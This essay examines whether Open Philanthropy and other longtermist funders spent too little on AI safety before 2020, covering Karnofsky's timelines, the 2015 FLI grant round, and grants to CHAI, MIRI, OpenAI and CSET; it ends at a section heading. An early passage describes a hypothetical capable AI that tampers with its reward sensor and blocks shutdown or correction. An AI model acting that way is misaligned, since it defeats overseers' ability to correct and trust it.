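# Did longtermist funders spend too little on AI safety before 2020?

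## What the charge says and which funders it concerns

AI safety is work to prevent catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence, including technical research, policy work and training people to do either. From 2015 to 2020 a small group of donors paid for much of it. The largest was Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. These donors ranked advanced AI among the gravest risks to humanity, and their critics say they gave far too little to reduce that risk. The critics say that, as a result, the few people working on the problem were not ready when the AI company OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020 and the chatbot ChatGPT in 2022.

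Alignment research is the technical part of AI safety, and it aims to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, illustrated why this is hard using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever behaviour earns it the most of a numerical reward. The AI company DeepMind had built a system that learned Atari video games this way, with the score as the reward. A far more capable system, free to act outside a game, could alter the sensor that reports the reward so that it always shows the maximum, then keep anyone from switching the system off or fixing the sensor. This would formally be a correct solution, but not the one the designers wanted. Testing might never expose the problem, because a weaker system would not find this solution.

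Field-building means spending on training, fellowships and institutions so that more people can work on a problem later. Karnofsky thought it could be worthwhile even if the research he funded produced nothing useful.

Timelines are estimates of when transformative or human-level AI will arrive. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined "transformative AI", Open Philanthropy's term, as AI that brings about a change at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He put the chance of it within twenty years at 10% or more. Timelines affect when a donor should spend, because a donor who expects such AI in ten years has only that long for the money to help, while one who expects it in sixty may do better to invest the money and wait until the problem is clearer.

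### The funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded. Through GiveWell he met Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and, as he recalled on the Dwarkesh Podcast, started a project to help them give away their fortune. Their foundation, Good Ventures, supplies the money, and Open Philanthropy's staff chose causes and recommended grants. According to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, the couple's fortune has provided most of the $7 billion that the organisation has given away. That figure includes AI safety, global health, farm animal welfare and other causes, which have always shared the same funding. Global health still receives a large amount. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, put the total for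 GiveWell's recommendations at $4.5 billion over three years.

Several smaller donors funded the field alongside Open Philanthropy. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, gave through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative until 2019, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund took over this role, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants from pooled donations, increased its pace of grantmaking the same year. An early Open Philanthropy survey of the field noted that Elon Musk had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, to pass on to researchers. But by 2016 Musk had turned to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. The charge therefore mainly concerns Open Philanthropy. This had not changed much by 2025, when Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*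 still described Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of the field's philanthropic money.

People now call these donors "longtermist funders", meaning that they give large weight to the far future and so to preventing human extinction or permanent collapse. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord coined "longtermism" around 2017, after some of the grants had been made, and it became a common label only later in the period. Karnofsky didn't use the term in his 2016 case for working on AI. He argued from a twenty-year window, the size of the possible catastrophe and how few others were paying attention. It is fairer to judge the funders of 2015 by what they wrote about AI at the time than by a doctrine that had no name yet.

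### The argument in five steps

Critics seldom set out the whole case in one place. As an argument it runs like this:

1. The funders ranked advanced AI among the most serious risks they knew of.
2. They spent little on it, relative to that ranking and to the money they had.
3. The field could have used more money well.
4. The extra work would have mattered when GPT-3 and ChatGPT arrived.
5. A careful funder could have judged all this at the time, without knowing how things turned out.

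A critic needs all five, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

The ranking is the easiest part of the charge to document. Karnofsky called AI "something of an outlier in terms of importance" and made it a major priority for 2016. But he also considered how neglected a cause was and how tractable, meaning whether anyone could do much about it, and tractability had long been his biggest reservation about AI. A funder using these criteria could sincerely rank a risk as the most important and still spend its next dollar elsewhere. The larger "bet" Karnofsky announced that year was mainly of senior staff time, which he considered scarcer than money.

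Whether the spending was small depends on what it is compared with. A grant that is a tiny share of a billionaire's fortune can double the budget of a research group with five employees. Annual totals also depend on the accounting, since a commitment counts in full when the funder approves it, even though the grantee may do the work over several years.

The claim that the field could have used more money is about absorptive capacity, meaning how much money a field can use well at a given time. In a 2016 post, Karnofsky saw few "shovel-ready" grants, meaning ones his staff could investigate and recommend quickly. Berger and Oehlsen wrote in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025) that the early field offered few obvious ways to improve outcomes. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, added in Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that both talent and strategic clarity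 had been short at first. All of this testimony comes from the funder, which has an interest in the answer. In the same 2016 post, however, Karnofsky also said that some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding.

A field's capacity depends partly on what funders did earlier. Berger wrote that many of the organisation's best grants became possible only after its staff had recruited a founder or in effect incubated a new group. If so, a more active funder might have partly relieved any shortage of good projects in 2016. How much it could have done, and how quickly, is one of the main questions the dispute depends on.

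Even if more money had bought competent work, that work might have been irrelevant by 2020. Karnofsky once gave significant weight to the objection that future AI would differ so much from the AI of the day that early technical research would rarely be relevant. He later discounted it, partly because it has less force if transformative AI might arrive within twenty years. But Open Philanthropy began funding AI safety in 2015, two years before the introduction of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. The objection applies less to field-building, because a researcher who trained in 2016 could change subject in 2019.

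"Unprepared" is also vague. The LessWrong forum post *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared* is about engaging with the wider world once public attention came. One person in the discussion said they had cut back on technical work in 2022 to do outreach because they expected interest to surge. More alignment papers would not have supplied spokespeople or policy proposals. A critic therefore has to say which kind of preparation was missing and which grants would have produced it.

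The last step is to judge the decision by the evidence funders had at the time, because the outcome also depended on luck. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10% or more. At the minimum, that left a 90% chance that it would not arrive by 2036, and in most of those cases a funder who had rushed money out in 2016 would have been early. One of Karnofsky's own reservations was that preventing catastrophic accidents might prove fairly easy and early work might look wasteful in hindsight. Critics who say funders spent too little are also relying on hindsight. So is the funder when it praises itself. Berger told Smith that the early AI bets "look quite prescient", but that remark is about choosing the right subject, not about how much to spend on it.

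"They should have known" can mean that the funders failed to act on their own beliefs, or that the beliefs were bad ones. The funders' own statements and financial records are enough to establish the first charge, but the second requires evidence that better forecasts were available at the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on alignment, criticized the beliefs in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025). He suspected that badly reasoned long timelines had controlled the funding.

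### A test for underinvestment

A usable definition is that the funders underinvested if moving a dollar from later years into 2015–2020 would have reduced the risk more than leaving it where it was. The size of the risk alone doesn't show that they spent too little. This definition suits Good Ventures, whose founders aim to spend down their money in their lifetimes, according to *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). For such a donor, holding back a dollar in 2017 mostly means giving it later, though it might also have gone to another cause.

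If a funder invests a dollar instead of spending it, it grows to (1 + *r*)^*n* dollars after *n* years at a yearly return of *r*. Spending the dollar early is better only if it reduces risk by more than (1 + *r*)^*n* times as much as each later dollar would. Over the eight years from 2017 to 2025, that factor is about 1.5 at a 5% return and about 2.1 at 10%.

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, gave reasons for both early and late work. Work that sets a field's course or helps it grow is worth more early because later work builds on it, while work on the details is worth more late, when people can see the danger more clearly. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who divides money between research and influence over AI developers. In their model, each extra dollar spent in a given year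 buys less than the one before, which is a reason to spread spending across years. Influence can also become more expensive as rivals enter the field, which is a reason to buy it early. The reasons to wait are that unspent money earns a return and that old research can lose its relevance as AI methods change.

The comparison concerns what an additional dollar would have achieved, rather than the average return on the money spent. In 2019 Open Philanthropy made a first grant of $250,000 to what became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars (MATS), a training programme whose first cohort had five fellows. By Berger's 2026 account, MATS now takes around 100 scholars per cohort and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. This is good evidence that early spending on field-building can achieve a lot. It is weaker evidence of underinvestment, because MATS was funded.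 A critic needs evidence about programmes that nobody funded, or that nobody founded because no funder was looking for them. One very successful programme does not show how many of those there were or how well they would have done.

On the other hand, what money can buy has changed. According to the description of 80,000 Hours' July 2025 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, work in the field had for years meant theorising with little feedback, but there were now plenty of concrete projects. This makes later spending more valuable, though it may do the same for earlier spending if the people who run those projects needed years of training first.

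Nobody can observe the risk that an unspent dollar would have removed, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as promising applicants who were not funded, researchers who left because they had no salary, and early results that later work depended on. The answer can also depend on whether one considers only what was known at the time or also what was learned later. Someone who knows about ChatGPT may find that more money in 2017 would have been better, but this doesn't show that anyone should have concluded so in 2017.

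### Three complaints that people run together

"They spent too little on AI safety" often carries two further complaints with it, about staff and about judgement.

The complaint about money is that longtermist funders spent too little in total on AI safety before 2020. Larger grants would have fixed this if good projects already had budgets prepared and were waiting for funding.

The complaint about staff is that Open Philanthropy employed too few people who could find and assess grants. If so, a bigger budget alone might have gone unspent. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical safety grants there, conceded that a lack of grantmaking capacity had held the work back too much over "the past year or two". He added that when his team looked for what it was missing, it found surprisingly few excellent grants ready to make. His concession and Berger's in 2025 that spending on technical safety had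 been "too slow" both concern the years after ChatGPT, not 2015–2020, though critics can fairly ask whether the same bottleneck existed earlier.

Critics also complain that the money went to the wrong projects. Yudkowsky argued that when funders who think the danger is distant and modest pay researchers to write papers just in case, the papers tend to do net harm. Other critics object to Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, arguing that OpenAI went on to speed up AI development. The complaint about projects is hard to reconcile with the charge that funders spent too little, because if their judgement was as poor as these critics believe, doubling their budget could have left the world worse prepared.

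## 2014–2016: AI risk goes from a tiny field to a declared priority

In 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford, published *Superintelligence*, a book about what could go wrong if machines became far more intelligent than people. As Open Philanthropy summarised the argument in its 2015 survey of the field, AI might advance very quickly from human level to well beyond it, and could become an extremely powerful agent whose goals conflict with human interests. One of Bostrom's deliberately simple examples is a factory system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and which turns the Earth into paperclips.

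Few people worked on AI safety in 2014, and almost all of the work took place at FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (Farquhar, 2017) estimates that the two spent $1.75 million on it that year. Farquhar's total for the field rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, by which time more than 50 organisations had some explicit AI safety programme. Farquhar forecast $10.5 million for 2017 but called this "a very loose guess".

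These totals measure spending, not commitments, and cover only organisations that set out to reduce the existential risk from superintelligent machines. Farquhar counted a share of the budget if an organisation also did other work. The totals exclude computer scientists who worked on software verification or transparency for other reasons, though some of their results may have been useful. The company figures are the roughest, since they rest on conversations about how much time individual researchers gave to safety and an assumed cost of $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. This costing method probably makes the growth look faster than it was. Several researchers left MIRI and FHI for DeepMind and OpenAI, and a move from a lightly funded nonprofit to OpenAI could raise someone's cost in the model about tenfold, whether or not their work became more useful.

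At the end of 2016, MIRI had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows, but its agenda placed little emphasis on deep learning, the neural-network approach behind most of the recent progress in AI. DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. Farquhar put OpenAI and Google Brain, another AI laboratory, at 0.5 to 1.5 researchers. The four main groups therefore had about a dozen people, not counting academics with grants. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that the field had 400 full-time equivalents in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025.

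Work on strategy, such as how governments and laboratories should handle advanced AI, grew by only about 20% in 2016. Farquhar suspected that it was harder to build a workforce for this work than for technical research. He warned of future gaps in guidance for policymakers and in communication with other AI researchers.

### The 2015 grant round

Much of the growth in 2016 came from a single grant programme. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), then an all-volunteer nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico and published an open letter calling for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". DeepMind's founders and the heads of AI research at several large companies signed it. According to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, that agreement moved Musk to pledge his $10 million, nearly six times what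 the whole field had spent in 2014. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge announced that most of the money was for technical research (CSER, 2015).

FLI invited proposals for about $6 million of it. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reported about 300 applications for about $100 million in total. Reviewers asked roughly the strongest quarter of applicants to submit full proposals.

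Open Philanthropy had sent two representatives to the conference and followed the round closely. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for catastrophic risks, read the first-round applications with Dario Amodei, a machine learning researcher who advised the organisation. They concluded that $6 million would leave promising projects unfunded, and Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,186,000 to FLI. Part of the problem was that Musk's gift had to be paid out evenly over three years, so FLI couldn't use the full amount if it backed any shorter projects. Awards went to 37 teams. Kumar gave the planned total as about $7 million, while FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* lists $6.5 million. Farquhar assumed that the winners spent 37% of the $6.5 million in 2016, which would be about $2.4 million, or nearly three-quarters of the field's growth that year.

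Applicants to the round asked for about fourteen times what FLI awarded. That ratio overstates unmet demand in the critics' favor, because reviewers rejected three-quarters of the applicants after a first look. If the remaining quarter had asked for average amounts, their requests would have come to about $25 million, or $18 million more than FLI awarded. Over three years, that difference is $6 million a year, nearly as much as the whole field spent in 2016.

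Open Philanthropy didn't think all of those projects deserved money. It found significantly fewer very strong proposals than it had expected from FLI's polling of reviewers, and it sized its grant so that FLI could fund every proposal the panel placed among the strongest. Funding the experts' top choices in 2015 therefore took about $7 million.

But the size of the grants affected who applied. FLI told finalists that requests under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy suspected that this pressure to ask for less, combined with long application forms and modest sums, had helped discourage some strong teams at leading institutions from applying and had contributed to the shortage of deep learning projects. In a later review, it was surprised to find that many three-year projects had budgets of around $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. Larger grants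 might have attracted stronger proposals, but nobody tested this in 2015.

The same review contains rare direct evidence about what an additional dollar bought. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cut-off before Open Philanthropy added its money. Judging by their first-year reports, six of those seemed to be going fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. This counts in favour of more funding, though a first-year report can't show whether a project made AI safer. Staff had also become more worried that some academics were describing research they would have done anyway as safety work. Of all 37 projects, staff thought four were especially likely to help the field grow and nine more were good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself. These opinions were tentative because staff had not studied the projects in depth.

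The round also took a lot of expert time. Amodei argued for eleven proposals that Open Philanthropy believed would otherwise have been eliminated in the first round. Ten of them advanced and four won grants. Lempel later thought that taking part had been worth the money, but was less sure it had been worth the hours he spent on it.

### How recent the conviction was

Karnofsky had known the arguments about AI since 2007 and had rejected them for most of that time. He described his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, which Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. He first heard the arguments from people around the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. He found the subject fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI need not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's views, which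 he took as a sign that experts had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state.

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute. He pointed to its lack of impressive achievements and endorsements, and added his own objection to its assumption that advanced AI would be an "agent", which chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. He thought people might instead build "tools", which would work out answers and leave the decisions to their users. He guessed that something like this objection explained the experts' silence.

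Over the next three years Karnofsky found that they had no such counterargument. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 he met more people in machine learning, and came to think their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious. He had skimmed *Superintelligence* before its release and thought its message was very similar to the one MIRI had been promoting without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it. Instead it received a good deal of praise, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that there was a real problem. None of the critics Karnofsky read used his distinction between tools and agents, and progress in reinforcement learning made him think that agents might be easier to build than tools. The Puerto Rico conference settled the matter for him. He concluded that no academic field had the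 relevant expertise, so he had learned very little from experts' silence.

In June 2014 Berger, in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, placed AI third among the catastrophic risks he would choose to work on, after biosecurity and geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate). He wasn't confident that AI deserved even third place, and guessed that it would get less money than the other two. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI substantially more promising than Berger did.

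In March 2015 Open Philanthropy still ranked biosecurity first. It called AI "highly important and worthy of investment" but was unsure how much other funders could add after Musk's $10 million, and thought the field was too small to justify a full-time specialist. By September it thought a specialist was justified. GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) reported that AI had become a higher priority and that a contractor was now investigating the field. The contractor, Daniel Dewey, later took the full-time post.

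Karnofsky ended the AI part of his account with the hope that, next time such a promising cause appeared, he would "recognize it faster". This is a real but limited admission about the years before 2016, because he also said he didn't feel that he should have, and easily could have, changed his mind sooner, though he allowed that others had educated themselves better with similar effort. Critics can reply that the book that moved him repeated, by his own description, much of what MIRI had been arguing for years. The biggest change was in how other people received the argument. That is legitimate evidence for someone who doesn't trust his own judgement of a technical question, but relying on it meant he would be convinced only after others were.

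### Karnofsky's case in May 2016

Two posts that May set out the new position. Since comparing AI to the agricultural or industrial revolution leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition of transformative AI. A system would count if it met any one of these conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing a technology that becomes the main driver of a transition on that scale.
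- It can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned over half of the world's wages, unaided and at about the cost of human workers.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, for instance as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons.

A system could meet the third condition while lacking many abilities that people have. This breadth affects the forecast, because the more routes there are to transformative AI, the more likely it is that one of them succeeds within a given period.

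Karnofsky estimated that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within twenty years. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would support this estimate, and highly confident that it would put the chance at 1% or more. He also thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was over a century away.

Karnofsky gave expert surveys little weight. In the one he considered most useful, which Vincent Müller and Bostrom published in 2014, researchers named the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. That level of ability was mostly a stricter standard than transformative AI, so a funder who took the median literally would have felt more urgency than Karnofsky's minimum implied. He discounted the answers because respondents seemed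 to be giving them off the cuff, and because people who agree to such surveys may be unusually excited about AI. But he also noted that respondents might not have allowed for how quickly money and people were entering the field, which would make their dates too late.

His main reasons came from long discussions with three machine learning researchers, Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. His reasoning started from an open question about how AI would advance. AI that could match people across many fields was probably a long way off if every human skill needed its own specialised breakthrough, but it could be much closer if a few general methods worked for many skills. Deep learning looked like a general method. In a standard image-recognition contest, the best team's error rate had fallen from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained human's 5.1%. Deep learning had also brought large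 gains in speech recognition and helped a DeepMind system beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's top Go players.

The three advisers and three other researchers then listed "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people manage and AI systems could not yet reproduce. The list was not obviously very long, many of the problems seemed likely to share solutions, and none clearly required decades of trial and error. Karnofsky contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where he could name several slow and difficult steps. He put the chance of such meat competing with ordinary meat within twenty years at 5% at most. The views of the people who worked on the list, taken together, suggested at least a 10% chance of transformative AI.

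Outsiders could check very little of this. The list was private, and Karnofsky wrote that he didn't expect the post to be highly convincing. He described the three advisers as close friends who were early in their careers and not a representative sample of the field. To test the organisation's views, his team asked 35 other AI researchers to talk and spoke with 25 of them. The team met fewer strong sceptics than expected, but a few prominent researchers they suspected were sceptical declined to talk. Most of those who did talk had given the risks little thought, which makes their general support weaker evidence.

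In the other post Karnofsky rated AI on Open Philanthropy's three criteria. He called its importance extremely high because he thought the stakes, even after discounting for a 10% chance that AI would matter within twenty years, exceeded those of any American policy issue the organisation had studied. He also rated it highly neglected. A few organisations worked on the risks, but few of their staff had experience in mainstream machine learning, and academic culture gave AI researchers little incentive to take up the subject. He rated its tractability only "reasonable". He had come to think that researchers could already work on problems such as getting a system to learn what people value, or keeping it reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

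Karnofsky called the prospect of transformative AI within twenty years urgent because philanthropy often takes a very long time to produce results, especially when its main contribution is to help a field grow. If he had thought the chance of transformative AI that soon was negligible, AI would still have been one of Open Philanthropy's focus areas, but with a lower priority.

### What a "major priority" meant

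The organisation's budget plans for the year did not reflect this urgency. In *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Karnofsky hoped to recommend at least $10 million in grants for each of biosecurity, criminal justice reform and farm animal welfare, but he set no such target for AI. He wrote that the organisation might or might not recommend a large amount for AI, and that the main aim was to prepare for later grants. The organisation did commit staff time to AI. Dewey would work on it full-time, and Karnofsky and Nick Beckstead, another senior staff member, would give it a significant part of their time, leaving less for choosing new causes and for other work across the organisation. Karnofsky accepted this trade-off for one year and planned to review it after that.

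This is the best documentary evidence for the critics' complaint that the funder's money did not follow its stated priorities. It is less damaging than it looks, because the other three causes had, or would soon have, a full-time specialist whose work was not held up by AI's demands on senior staff. Karnofsky also expected AI grants to take far more work to find. He had four kinds in mind: quick grants to existing groups; support for technical research through academic centres, workshops and calls for proposals; independent policy analysis; and fellowships to bring in people who understood both machine learning and its risks. He warned that the organisation might not recommend large sums for a long time, and he wanted wide advice before any major grant, partly because he feared doing harm.

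His conviction also had limits. He expected AI to do more good than harm on balance. He thought a global catastrophe from an AI accident did not have "a high overall likelihood", because he expected people to take precautions, though he could imagine changing his mind about this significantly within a year. He worried that he was in an echo chamber of close advisers and friends from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. He called his views "fairly representative, but not perfectly representative" of those of the staff working on AI.

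There is therefore good evidence that Open Philanthropy ranked AI among the gravest risks from the spring of 2016. As an institution, it did not do so in 2014, and the claim is only partly right for most of 2015, because biosecurity still came first. Musk committed more than eight times as much as Open Philanthropy to the 2015 programme, and did so several months earlier. Karnofsky also held his beliefs about AI risk tentatively, which is relevant to any accusation that Open Philanthropy failed to act on its beliefs.

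## 2015–2020: What the funders spent, and on what

Open Philanthropy committed at least $115 million to reducing risks from advanced AI between 2015 and 2020. Of that, $85 million went to OpenAI and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a new policy think tank at Georgetown University. Neither was mainly an alignment research group. Grants to everyone else totalled at least $30 million. Nearly half of that $30 million went to MIRI, although Open Philanthropy doubted the value of MIRI's main research programme.

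The table sums fifteen grants that Open Philanthropy filed under AI risk, with amounts in millions of dollars. It leaves out smaller grants, including some to university machine learning groups, so every total is a minimum. CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and BERI is the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative.

| Year | Grants counted | Committed | Without OpenAI and CSET | With OpenAI and CSET spread over their terms |
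|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | FLI 1.19 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2016 | CHAI 5.56; MIRI 0.50 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |
| 2017 | OpenAI 30.00; MIRI 3.75; FHI 2.00; BERI 0.40 | 36.1 | 6.1 | 16.1 |
| 2018 | AI fellowship 1.25; MIRI retraining programme 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| 2019 | CSET 55.00; MIRI 2.65; AI fellowship 2.33; CHAI 0.20 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 26.2 |
| 2020 | MIRI 7.70; AI fellowship 2.30 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 21.0 |
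| Total | | 115.0 | 30.0 | 82.0 |

### Why the yearly figures jump

Commitments are counted in full when they are approved, so all of CSET's $55 million falls in 2019, although the grant was meant to last five years, at an average of $11 million a year. About $33 million of it was for work after 2020. OpenAI's $30 million covered three years at $10 million each. Counted as commitments, the grants in the table fall by 96% from 2017 to 2018 and then grow 43-fold in 2019. If the two big grants are spread over their terms, the totals are $16 million in 2017, $11 million in 2018 and $26 million in 2019. Critics who quote the 2018 commitments and defenders who quote those for 2019 can therefore be accurate but still give a false picture of how much work the money was paying for.

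*Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, an outside analysis written in 2022 as a work trial for the research group Epoch, can be used to estimate how much the table misses. It fitted a straight line to the yearly totals for 2015–2021, and the line rises by about $9.3 million a year in 2020 prices. The fit is loose because the totals vary so much from year to year. If there were no trend, chance would produce a slope this steep about one time in nine.

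A line fitted this way passes through the average of its data, so the total can be estimated from the published forecasts. The forecast for 2025 was $105 million, or about $96 million in 2020 prices. In 2018, the middle year of the data, the line's value is about $31 million. At that average, spending over the seven years from 2015 to 2021 comes to roughly $216 million. At least $56 million of that was for 2021, when Open Philanthropy renewed its support for CSET and CHAI. That leaves at most about $160 million for 2015–2020, so the true total is between $115 million and $160 million.

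Some relevant money falls outside both figures because Open Philanthropy filed it under other headings. In 2018 it put together a large package for FHI in Oxford, and it had committed $12,250,810 of this when the award text reproduced on the Longterm Wiki was written. The package paid for work on AI risk, biosecurity and macrostrategy (broad questions about humanity's long-term prospects). One of its largest parts was partly for FHI's Governance of AI programme. Open Philanthropy also gave FLI $450,000 in general support from 2017 to 2019 under global catastrophic risks, though Good Ventures also tagged the 2019 part as AI.

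Relying on the downloadable databases can cause further errors. The Epoch work trial found only three grants labelled as AI risk in Open Philanthropy's downloadable file, so it used the website's categories instead. Databases can also list different amounts for the same grant. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* gives $6,243,750, while Open Philanthropy gives $7,703,750, because another donor was to supply the difference.

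### CHAI and the university grants

In August 2016 Open Philanthropy made a field-building grant of $5,555,550 over five years to launch CHAI under Stuart Russell. It expected a centre at a major university to make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety and consider a career in it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre would help establish the subject as a normal part of machine learning. Its unfinished study of how philanthropists build fields suggested that successful field-builders very often funded new academic centres.

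Russell estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged $1.1 million a year. Russell had about $2.1 million from other sources, but most of it was already accounted for or soon would be, and the largest part was spread over ten years. He had also applied to a very competitive National Science Foundation programme for $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the centre substantial money soon.

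This is some of the best evidence that a credible group could have used more money. Open Philanthropy considered Russell more focused on the risks it cared about than any comparably senior mainstream academic it knew of. But $7 million a year was his estimate of what the centre might eventually spend, and he didn't yet have the staff to spend it. When Open Philanthropy made the grant, it recorded a 50% chance that within two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with one or more of its technical advisers. Given that forecast, it was not expecting the centre to need $7 million a year any time soon. It could still have promised more money on condition that the centre grew, as it did with FHI in 2018, when part of the package depended on successful hiring.

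Later support for CHAI was modest until the end of the period. In 2019 Open Philanthropy added $200,000 over two years for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. The 2021 renewal was nearly $12 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy, more than double the original yearly rate. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration* records a grant of $403,890 to BERI in July 2017 for its own core costs and its work with CHAI.

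FHI received its first AI grant, worth $1,995,425, in March 2017. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the institute to use it mainly to build up its reserves and hire new staff. Although the grant was filed under AI, it also notionally included earlier support for a biosecurity researcher.

### MIRI: a small grant, then larger ones

Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, in 2016, was for $500,000. It had considered giving about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Farquhar counted only about a dozen people across the four main technical safety groups at the end of 2016. The larger grant could have increased that number by a third to a half.

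Open Philanthropy turned this option down after an unusually thorough review. MIRI chose five of its best recent results, most of them about "logical uncertainty", which concerns how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Chris Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight outside academics (seven computer science professors and a graduate student) reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

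The reviewers mostly found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, with one paper a clear exception. Open Philanthropy summed up its advisers' view by comparing the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years, the scenario in which Karnofsky thought AI safety was most urgent.

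MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they didn't have time for the long discussions it thought they would need. Open Philanthropy admitted that few people were clearly qualified to judge the research. Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about such problems the longest and was the most optimistic about the research. These doubts about its own review were one reason for Open Philanthropy to give something. Others were MIRI's early work in describing the alignment problem, the many hours MIRI's senior staff had put into the review, and the hope that MIRI would bring more technical people into the field. MIRI was also one of the few groups that could take money at once. Its executive director, Nate Soares, said it could operate on $3–4 million a year, up from about $2 million. It would have put any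 money beyond that into prizes for solving open problems, for which it had $5 million in mind.

MIRI (2016) welcomed the $500,000 as its largest grant to date and expected it to help double the research team again, provided that other donors kept giving. A year later Open Philanthropy renewed its support early and increased it to $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the change largely to a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for handling logical uncertainty. The reviewer was a respected machine learning researcher with an interest in safety, and Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic. The other main reason was that Open Philanthropy had made several more AI grants since 2016, so it worried less than it had then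 that a large grant to MIRI would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

From 2019, Open Philanthropy let a panel, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, decide the size of its grants to MIRI. The first of these was $2,652,500 over two years, as recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*. The next, in February 2020, was $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) calculated that this grant and the remaining $1.06 million from the previous one would provide $4.38 million a year, or roughly 60% of its expected budget.

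Open Philanthropy's yearly support for MIRI thus grew almost ninefold in four years, though the funder never said it had become convinced. In 2017 it was still sceptical of the research, but thought there was now a more robust case that the work had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". In 2020 it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and attributed the amount to the committee's combined judgement. If uncertain research with a small chance of great value deserved more than $4 million a year in 2020, it is hard to see why it deserved only $500,000 in 2016, when hardly anyone else was doing such work. The logical induction review and the fear of sending the wrong signal each explain some of the difference. But that fear was about Open Philanthropy's reputation and other people's impressions, not what MIRI's researchers could achieve.

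### Fellowships, retraining and MATS

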